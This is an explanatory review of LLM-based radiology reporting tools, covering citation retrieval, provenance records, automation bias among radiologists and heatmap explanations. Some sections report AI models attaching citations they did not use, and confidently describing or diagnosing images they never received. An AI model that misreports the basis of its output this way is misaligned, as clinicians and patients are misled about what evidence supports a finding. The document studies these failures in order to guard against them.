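Radiologists need some information that isn't on the scan. If the patient with the nodule once had colon cancer, a new nodule elsewhere in the lungs is more worrying, and that history may be in a surgeon's note from years ago. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) describes how systems include such history in the text they write. A search engine searches the patient's record for passages relevant to the question, the software adds them to the language model's instructions, and the model writes its answer from them. If the search misses the surgeon's note, the model can't use or cite it.

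*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool of this kind used in Duke University's health system. Scout searches clinical notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes. It attaches a citation to every claim as it writes the answer, and clicking the citation opens a card with the source passage. It does not diagnose or read images, so it could supply the history for a radiology report but not the findings. Over 11 months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks.

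People have checked some of Scout's links. A manual review of 187 claims from an earlier trial found no fabrications. However, Duke's innovation institute both built the tool and wrote the paper, and the sample is small. If the claims were independent, a true fabrication rate as high as about 1.6% could still produce no cases in 187. In daily use, it is up to clinicians to click the links and check the claims. They seem to like having that option. In *["I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?]*, participants who tested a different tool for extracting facts from notes particularly valued being able to jump to the original passage.

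 One participant in that 2026 study said that it "makes it easy to verify" a fact.

An ordinary program can check one part of a citation, whether the quotation appears in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Most of the models supplied genuine quotations for over 90% of their claims. Another language model then judged whether each quotation supported the whole claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98% of its claims, but only 37% were judged fully supported. The highest share for any model was 78%.

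When the researchers searched the same guideline sections again for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from Claude Opus 5 rose to 85%. The guidelines had often supported its claims, but the original quotations were too short to show it. Guidelines are tidier than patient records, so these rates may not carry over to a tool like Scout.

### What a complete record assures

Kazemzadeh and Naderi want the reporting system to keep AI suggestions, user edits, imported measurements, template and model versions, exports and the final approval. A complete record shows where a statement came from, which software version contributed to it, what people changed, and who approved it. The statement can still be false, because a radiologist can approve a wrong measurement even when its record is complete.

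Current standards require much less than that. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires software to label any record that AI has influenced, but makes the details optional, including the model, its version, its inputs and the human reviewer. The label alone does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the record. HL7's draft of the next version of FHIR requires each reference in a provenance record to identify its source unambiguously, but the reference doesn't have to lead to a retrievable copy, so an investigator might learn exactly which file a statement came from and be unable to open it.

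Approval is better defined. IHE encodes the radiologist's signature as a provenance record that points to the report and usually to the coded findings, typically in a specific version. Without this record, IHE notes, recipients can only presume that the named radiologist approved a report marked "final". IHE's draft does not yet settle how to record smaller edits, such as when a radiologist accepts a set of spine measurements but replaces one of them.

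The signed report also omits AI findings that the radiologist rejected. IHE leaves those to other systems' logs, so a hospital that keeps only the report can't tell whether the software missed a second nodule or the radiologist deleted it. The logs need protection too. A security review at Duke found that Scout's audit logs had to be independently verifiable, so the developers began sending copies of all prompts and responses to the health system's protected log index.

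Suppose the nodule turns out a year later to be a cancer that was already growing when the report called it stable. An investigator who has the full record, and not just the report's text, can open both images to see whether they show the same nodule, find out whether the 7 mm measurement came from software or a radiologist, and read the draft from before any edits. If a software version matched the wrong nodules, the hospital can search for every other report that used it and ask radiologists to reread those scans.

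## Why can a fully traced statement still be clinically wrong?

An evidence link can lead to a source that is wrong, or to a good source that does not support the sentence. Links also cannot show that the draft left something out.

### A worked count

In an invented example, a group of patients has 100 real lung nodules, and AI drafts describe 95 nodules, each with a link to an image and a measurement. Radiologists later find that 85 of the 95 are real. The other 10 are blood vessels, which can look like small round spots where a CT slice cuts across them. Each description also compares the nodule with an earlier scan, and for 5 of the 85 real nodules the software used the wrong earlier scan.

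| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentences with a link | 95 / 95 | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 85 / 95 | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 85 / 100 | 85% |
| Sentences that are right, including the comparison | 80 / 95 | 84% |

An audit that counted only links would give these drafts the same perfect score as drafts from a system that found all 100 nodules and never mistook a vessel for one.

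### The source is wrong

For one of the 10 vessels, the software draws a line across the bright spot, stores a diameter of 7 mm and links the report's sentence to that measurement. The line is on the right image and the diameter may be exact. The record correctly describes these steps, but the software mistakenly measured a vessel.

An old report can be a faulty source in the same way. The radiologists who checked the training labels for MRI2Rep, the liver MRI model from Li and colleagues, kept 98.1% of those for hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. But they compared the labels with the written reports, not the scans, so if the original radiologist had mistaken a harmless lesion for cancer, a label that repeated the mistake would have passed. The percentage also covers only labels the language model produced, so it would not have fallen if the model had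 skipped a tumour described in a report.

The model's own drafts scored much lower than its labels. On 383 scans not used in training, MRI2Rep reported a lesion in 76.0% of patients with one and correctly reported none in 68.4% of patients without. It scored 29.4% for identifying each lesion's type and location, on a measure that combines the share of predicted lesions that were right with the share of true lesions it found. The reference answers for these scores also came from the written reports.

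Only one of the tests used the scans as the reference. Two radiologists looked at the MRI images and rated 40 AI reports and 60 original reports without knowing which were which. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. A reader who saw only the 98.1% figure could easily mistake it for the system's accuracy.

### The source does not support the sentence

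A draft might describe "a 7 mm nodule with spiky edges" and link the sentence to a measurement that records only the diameter. The measurement is accurate, but it doesn't support the mention of spiky edges, which raise suspicion of cancer. Zhang and colleagues put such partial support in a separate category when they tested guideline quotations.

A cited source can also fully support a statement and still be irrelevant to the patient. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI statement that "cardiomegaly is absent", meaning that the heart is not enlarged. The statement cites a reference article with a sentence about the absence of cardiomegaly. That sentence supports the statement's wording, but the statement is false for a patient whose own report describes an enlarged heart.

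The researchers trained software to check statements against both the patient's report and the cited text. They set each checker to accept 90% of well-supported test examples, then gave it AI-written statements that agreed with the report but had an irrelevant citation. General-purpose language models without this training accepted 83% of these statements on average, while the trained checkers accepted 17%. The general-purpose models accepted only 23% to 38% of statements that contradicted the report, so they seem to have checked the report and mostly ignored the citation.

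The stricter checkers also rejected more statements that they should have accepted. When the citations came from articles outside their training data, they accepted between 18% and 73% of the statements that agreed with the report and had a supporting citation, while the untrained language models accepted 79% to 95%. All the checkers depend on a written report, so they can't catch an error the radiologist made or check a draft for a scan no radiologist has reported yet.

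In the largest recent test of medical citations, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. They could score about half of the 24,060 statements against a cited page, and they estimated that 56.7% of those were supported (plausible range 45% to 69%). One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep their child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

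The team also graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%).

This result is weaker than it looks, because software scored both how well the answers were supported and how good they were. The program that judged support agreed with people on only 81% of statements, and errors of that size could hide a modest relationship. Among shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. A strong relationship would probably still have shown up, so in this setting well-supported answers were not noticeably more likely to be good. The rates don't carry over to radiology, where the source is usually a scan and not a web page.

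### The diagnosis or the comparison is wrong

A sentence can describe the image correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Doctors can destroy a liver tumour by ablation, often by heating it through a needle. On a later MRI with contrast dye, the treated area may still look bright, much as a living tumour does. Such patients accounted for 34.1% of MRI2Rep's false positives. In one case the draft reported two active lesions where the radiologist had described only the effects of treatment. A link from "active tumour" to the image would have led to a real bright area. To see the mistake, a reader needs the treatment history, which Li and colleagues suggest giving to future versions of the model.

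A comparison with an earlier scan can mislead even when both measurements are right. Suppose a nodule measured 4 mm on a chest CT six months ago, 7 mm on an emergency department CT ten days ago, and 7 mm today. If the software compares today's scan with the most recent one, it will write "stable compared with the prior CT" and link the sentence to two accurate measurements of the same nodule. The sentence is true of those ten days, but it leaves out the growth over six months, which might call for a biopsy.

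Kazemzadeh and Naderi list wrong comparisons among the failures their proposed system must handle. Their controls include matching the scans' identification numbers and warning when two scans used different settings. These can catch a retrieval mistake, but neither would flag the emergency scan, which belongs to the right patient and may have used the same settings.

Retrieving more material before drafting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), two physicians assessed a model's drafts for 22 X-ray examinations, written with and without a retrieval step. Retrieval reduced some kinds of unsupported content, but the physicians' notes on what was wrong or missing still mentioned comparison with an earlier scan for 9 of the 22 drafts. The physicians also entered something under both "wrong"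 and "missed" for every draft, with or without retrieval. The sample is small, and the researchers could not independently confirm which files the physicians had seen.

### The link came after the text

A language model can cite a source that it didn't use to write the statement, though readers tend to assume the statement came from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped to produce it. A model that learned "the capital of Germany is Berlin" during training can write the sentence from memory and then cite any passage that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation is correct but unfaithful.

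Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model's citations show where its answers came from. They had Command R+ answer questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations, then copied a few words of each answer into a different passage and asked again. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words rather than citing the source of its answer. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 12% of the time when the passage was random.

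*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model and stricter scoring. The original 57% came from answers in which the copied words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan counted every cited claim they tested and required the citation to move for that same claim. The rate for relevant but uncited passages fell to 14.0% on questions from the same source, and ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four sets of questions.

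In one case the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Someone who looked up that citation would find the expected words there and might not check further.

The 57% therefore shouldn't be quoted as a general rate, and even the lower figures are open to dispute. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None had a detectably lower rate than the model it was trained from, and one had a slightly higher rate. Neither study used medical questions.

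Some radiology methods are designed to add links to finished text. In some of these, one model writes the text and a separate model then locates its phrases on the image. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar step. It instructs a language model to insert boxes into existing reasoning without changing the wording, placing each box immediately before the sentence about that region. A reader who sees the box first could easily think that it led to the sentence. Yang and colleagues note that even when a model predicts the locations itself, this does not guarantee that the image content there determined the text.

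An unfaithful link can still support a true sentence, so it may not harm the current patient, but people may wrongly infer that the software will be right about the next one. If software writes "stable" mainly because most follow-up reports in its training data use that word, and then attaches two matching measurements, the report is right for every patient whose nodule has not changed. The software would also write "stable" for a patient whose nodule has grown. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a model that did base its sentence on the bright spot would still be wrong if the spot was a vessel.

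*ProvenAI* (2026) tests whether each text source influenced an answer by removing the sources one at a time and checking whether the answer or its citations change. It scores this influence separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the expected documents. The equivalent test for a report drafted from a scan is to remove the image and check whether the report changes.

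### Descriptions of images the model never received

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images but removed the images. The questions covered 20 categories in medicine and other fields. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions researchers commonly use in testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The medical images they invented tended to show disease. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images, its diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancers that would need urgent action.

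The same team trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out questions, it beat every image-reading model tested and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. This result mostly reflects a flaw in the benchmark, whose wording gave away many of the answers. The image-reading models may still have used the X-rays they received, but correct answers and plausible visual explanations are poor evidence that a model used the image.

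*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) examined what determines the diagnosis a model invents when it has no image. Vohra told three models that an image was attached when none was, and had them fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. They could leave the diagnosis blank. Each model received 13 versions of the prompt, all but one of which gave the patient's age, sex and race. When told the image was a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 43, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no diagnosis. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black adults in the United States, so the answers may reflect how common the disease is, bias in the training data, or both.

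The form also shows why a provenance record needs a source other than the model. When Vohra asked Claude about a skin mole on a 65-year-old white man with no image attached, Claude marked the image as present in all 100 attempts. It diagnosed melanoma in 94 of them. In 62 of those, the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. Hospital software that read only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the warning.

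These results depend heavily on the setup. Claude declined to diagnose in all 100 attempts when Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion". The prompt contained a false statement, and the models were general-purpose and have since been replaced by newer versions. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a radiology drafting product would fail this way. The failure is still plausible in a hospital, because an image can fail to upload or software may pass along only the patient's details.

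Nobody can identify such a failure by reading a single draft. *Mirage Probes* (2026) explains that researchers have to infer it by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. Training can help in the simplest case, when the image is blank. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), retraining eliminated invented descriptions of blank images, but it also made the model refuse to answer some questions about valid ones. Most of the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that were not the ones in question. A chest X-ray from the wrong patient or date would be such an image.

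### Findings that nobody wrote down

The 15 nodules missing from the worked count have no sentences and therefore no links. Completeness of linking is the number of linked sentences divided by the number of sentences that need a link, so leaving out a nodule can't lower it. If software can't outline a faint nodule well enough to link its sentence, dropping that sentence raises completeness even though it makes the report worse.

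Omissions also make up a large share of the errors in other AI-written medical text. In the test by Agnoli and colleagues, 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, and 11% were for stated errors. Kazemzadeh and Naderi propose requiring evidence and warning about unsupported claims to guard against hallucinated findings. For omissions, they propose a full review of the images, performance testing, and monitoring of discrepancies.

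Normal statements such as "no pleural effusion" raise a different problem because they can't be traced to a single image or measurement. Software could link the statement to the whole scan, but the same link would fit any sentence in the report. If the recorded origin is a template default, as Kazemzadeh and Naderi allow, the template may insert the statement for every patient, including one with fluid in the chest.

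In ultrasound, even the whole set of saved images may not be enough to verify a report. The operator moves a probe over the body, watches the live picture and saves only some of it. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) points out that the report may then describe parts of the examination that nobody archived. "No gallstones" could be correct, based on a careful live search, even if no saved image proves it. A model trained to imitate such reports learns to write statements that its images can't support. The paper's method therefore checks each report statement against the saved images before using it as a positive example in training.

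### What links can still catch

Links are still useful because requiring a source can prevent errors before a radiologist sees them. When Li and colleagues made the language model quote a sentence from the report for each liver cancer label, it produced 426 labels instead of 503, but the radiologists kept more of them, 418 instead of 392.

Links also make some errors much quicker to find. A radiologist who opens the link to a supposed nodule can scroll through the neighbouring slices to check whether it ends, as a nodule does, or continues as a tube, as a vessel does. This works only if the link opens the scan itself rather than a still image. For a wrong comparison, the date of the linked scan may be enough to reveal the mistake.

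In the worked count, the drafts contain 30 errors: 10 vessels reported as nodules, 5 wrong comparisons and 15 missed nodules. A radiologist who opened all 95 links and judged every one correctly could remove the vessels and fix the comparisons. The remaining 85 sentences would then all be right, and positive predictive value would rise from 89% to 100%. Sensitivity would still be 85%, because only a search of the scans can find the 15 missed nodules.

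A missing link can also be a useful warning when the sentence should have one. A report of a new 7 mm nodule with no linked image or measurement deserves suspicion. But a system that flagged every unlinked sentence would flag "no pleural effusion" and much of the rest of a normal report, and radiologists would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Software can also search the scan for the missing evidence. *EviGround-CT* (2026) describes a model that tries to outline the region on a chest CT scan that matches each finding in an AI-written report. In one example, the draft and the reference report used different words for a dense patch in the middle lobe of the right lung, and the outlines for the two descriptions overlapped. In a test on reports with known locations, however, the model's outlines scored only 0.286 for overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, so a missing or misplaced outline may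 come from an error in the outlining rather than in the draft.

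## How often do radiologists go along with AI output that is wrong?

In experiments, radiologists often go along with wrong AI output. Nobody seems to have measured how often they sign errors that came from AI drafts in everyday work. Most of the experiments use mammograms and software that suggests a category or marks a suspicious area. Only a few have planted errors in written drafts, so any estimate of how often radiologists accept errors in drafts is partly a guess.

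### Commission, omission and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to trust what an automated system reports, or fails to report, over other available evidence. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting a false finding, such as a draft's "small left pleural effusion" in a patient with no fluid around the lungs, and an error of omission by missing something because the software did not mention it. If a draft leaves out a nodule in the left lung, the software has made a mistake, but the radiologist makes an error of omission only by missing the nodule too. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, trace this distinction to 1990s research on aircraft cockpits.

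Anchoring is the pull of an early piece of information on a later judgment. It can shift an answer without replacing it. Suppose a radiologist measures a nodule at 7 mm, then sees that the draft gives 11 mm, and settles on 9 mm. Researchers express the size of this shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

In this example, the radiologist's shift toward the draft is (9 − 7) / (11 − 7) = 0.5, where 7 is their first judgment, 9 is their final one and 11 is the draft's figure. A value of 0 means that the radiologist ignored the draft, and 1 means that they adopted its figure. The shift helps if the draft is closer to the truth than the first judgment. Radiologists can also anchor on their own first impression, for example when they dismiss a correct draft because it contradicts what they first saw. The formula requires an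 independent first judgment, which a radiologist who opens the draft before the scan never forms.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI estimate for each image. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6–11% that an older review found in other medical fields. The AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Under time pressure, wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

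### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this in radiology. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing and categorising breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the results for each level of experience.

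| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, while very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, rated five or six correctly. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

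The gap between the columns overstates the harm from a wrong suggestion, because the first column shows ratings made with a correct suggestion rather than with no suggestion. Suppose, for illustration, that inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of these mammograms correctly on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points, and correct ones would have raised it by 15.

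In an earlier experiment that Sánchez cites, incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A senior radiologist checking a trainee's draft may be similarly prone to accept its errors.

Agreement with wrong output also doesn't prove that the output caused the error. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, in which the AI was wrong 120 times. The assisted diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of those cases, but the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of them, and only 12 changed from correct to incorrect.

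That is a harm rate of only 0.2% across all the assisted diagnoses, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. When the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right unassisted, the pathologist switched to the wrong answer at least 31% of the time. This is because at most 39 of the 120 cases can have had a correct unassisted diagnosis, namely the 12 that changed and the 27 in which the pathologist did not match the AI. These counts are small, and some of the 12 might have changed on a second reading without AI.

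### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested what happens when software misses a cancer. Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham led the team. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial product from Lunit, which outlined suspicious areas and gave each a score up to 100, showing only those that scored at least 10. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

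The product made these errors itself, but the researchers chose cases to include many of them. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in 14 others. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about 10 cancers) to 39% with it (5 to 6). The researchers picked these cases because the AI failed on them, not because the readers had done well in the first round, so the fall is unlikely to be regression to the mean.

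For the 14 false alarms, the readers did better with AI. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly dismissed about 3 of the 14 alone and between 5 and 6 with AI. This may be because a low AI score, such as 10 out of 100, implies that cancer is unlikely in the area the AI has outlined. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on a normal mammogram when they read it alone, but only two did so after the AI outlined three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

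Both results could also be explained by the readers marking fewer areas in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The scores and the missing marks may have reassured them, or they may have become stricter for some other reason. Because the reading with AI always came second, we can't tell which happened.

### What the eye tracking adds

In the cases with missed cancers, readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' interpretation that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area. In the false-alarm cases, each pause lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. AuntMinnie reports these shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract lists them under the false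 alarms.

These differences are statistically detectable but small. A 6% drop in the rate of pauses hardly explains a near-halving of the cancers found. A reader can also look directly at a cancer and decide that it is harmless, and an average rate over the whole image can't distinguish that from never looking at it. Gaze did not change when the AI was right, which is puzzling because readers couldn't know which suggestions were wrong, though the images may have differed.

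Jessie Gommers and colleagues found a clearer shift in attention in another mammography study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The 12 radiologists spent more time on the areas that the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Their accuracy improved overall. Looking less at the rest of the breast is efficient if the AI has marked the right places, but it could lead radiologists to miss cancers that the AI did not flag.

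A study of chest X-rays had a different result. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. When a box correctly marked the nodule, the radiologists looked at more of the lungs. In the session with boxes, 12 X-rays had a nodule but no box anywhere on the image. One radiologist found 8 of those 12 nodules in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7.

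The radiologist who lost six nodules also did worse on false boxes and read much faster than the other two, taking about five seconds per X-ray in the correctly marked cases. Averaging the three readers' results would have hidden that one of them was more or less copying the software. Three readers are too few to show how common such radiologists are.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

A radiologist can check a false finding by looking at the part of the scan where the AI reported it, but can catch a missing finding only by searching the whole scan. A well-written draft can make that search feel unnecessary.

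Experience seems to protect radiologists less against AI's omissions than against its false suggestions. The most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were the best at resisting wrong categories, yet the screening readers in Nottingham had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many cancers the AI had missed. Roy and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis in which older mammography software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating. Good readers may lose more sensitivity because they would have found more of the unmarked cancers alone.

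*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI, and 62% when the software withheld doubtful predictions. But withholding also increased false negatives, perhaps because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

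Marking more areas also slows reading. In the Nottingham study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which is difficult with any detector.

When AI misses a nodule, a draft report can be worse than detection software. The software leaves the image unmarked, whereas the draft may state that "the lungs are clear". A radiologist who accepts that sentence has both missed the nodule and approved a false statement, which makes the error hard to classify as only omission or only commission.

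### How far the results apply to report drafts

The experiments contained far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally meet. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms in the Dratsch experiment and 47% of the cases in Nottingham. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 heatmap experiment that also altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. With only a few readers, the experiments needed such high rates to get enough wrong cases, but these rates make the total harm look much larger than it would be with a good product.

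Radiologists could be more likely to follow a given error in practice than in experiments. Readers who see many errors may become suspicious, and they have reason to search harder when a test set contains many cancers. The Dratsch experiment built trust with 10 correct suggestions, while a radiologist who has used a reliable product for a year may have seen thousands. The readings in that experiment also had no consequences for patients, which could have made participants either less careful or more willing to disagree with the AI.

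Results from real screening programmes vary with the software. Roy and colleagues cite a large American study from 2007 in which accuracy was lower with computer-aided detection than without it (0.871 against 0.919, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard double reading (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). The fact that radiologists may follow wrong output in laboratory studies therefore doesn't show that a product does harm overall.

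Unlike a category or a box, a draft report contains many statements to check, and Roy and colleagues cite research in which automation bias increased when the output was harder to verify. But a radiologist has to read and edit a draft, which may demand more attention than accepting a number.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this situation. Eight residents and medical students reported on 35 chest X-rays in their own words, in an empty template, and in a template that AI had already filled in. The four novices looked at the X-ray for an average of 28.4 seconds when writing freely, 16.5 seconds with the empty template and 8.8 seconds with the AI-filled one. The more experienced readers, who looked for 8.1 seconds when writing freely, changed little.

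With both templates, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to anything outside the lungs and heart, because the template did not ask about them. They could therefore miss a small cancer at the top of a lung. Gaze did not differ statistically significantly between the empty and AI-filled versions, so the template itself explains much of the change. Accuracy also rose with AI, though readers always used the AI version last. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment does not show how readers would have handled a bad suggestion.

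### Errors planted in draft text

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted one to three errors in half of the simulated AI drafts for 20 chest CT scans. Three readers, one board-certified and two in training, edited the drafts into final reports. These reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 when readers started from a normal template. This difference could easily be due to chance.

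The paper doesn't report how many planted errors survived, but its averages imply that the 30 reports that started from drafts contained about eight significant errors in total. Roughly 15 of those reports began with at least one planted error, so the readers probably removed a good share, unless many planted errors were too minor to count. The software also highlighted every abnormal statement in the draft, true or false, which would help a reader notice an invented nodule but not a missing one. Several of the researchers work for a2z Radiology AI, which builds drafting software.

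The clearest count of uncorrected errors in AI drafts comes from outside radiology. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of these on average. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem. Only one doctor addressed all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

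Training in AI does not seem to be enough to stop physicians from going along with wrong output. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Physicians given language-model advice with serious planted errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

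Radiologists have also been given wrong written advice that came from the AI itself, not from researchers inserting errors. Jiyoung Song and colleagues gave ten readers diagnostic suggestions from language models for 100 chest imaging cases. In one case, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, four of five readers accepted a wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, for a mass in the chest wall. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, while more persuasive rationales increased them.

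Radiologists do much better when their task is to find errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. When Corbière and colleagues planted five to seven errors in a report, radiologists logged 4.2 on average, so they missed some even when they were looking for them.

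The doctors in the patient-message experiment caught about a third of the flawed drafts. Spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups are probably easier to spot than bad medical advice, which explains some of the difference. But a radiologist validating AI drafts, like a doctor working through a queue of drafted messages, mostly expects to approve them, whereas a proofreader expects to find errors.

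## Do explanations help radiologists tell right AI output from wrong?

Explanations sometimes help radiologists reject wrong AI output, but they can also make it more convincing. In one experiment published in 2026, heatmaps roughly halved how often breast radiologists followed wrong advice. In another published that year, better rationales made readers of chest scans more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Differences in what the two kinds of explanation contain account for part of this apparent conflict.

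### How software computes a heatmap

A heatmap is a coloured layer over the scan, brightest where the image did most to raise the model's score for a finding. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used method for making heatmaps. The method works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. The last layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a chest X-ray model with 1,024 of these grids, each 7 by 7 cells.

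Suppose the model scores an X-ray for "nodule". Grad-CAM calculates how much that score would change if the value in each cell rose slightly, then averages over the cells to give each grid a weight:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here y is the nodule score, A_k(i, j) is the value of grid k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells, 49 in this case. Grad-CAM then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces any negative total with zero:

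H(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j))

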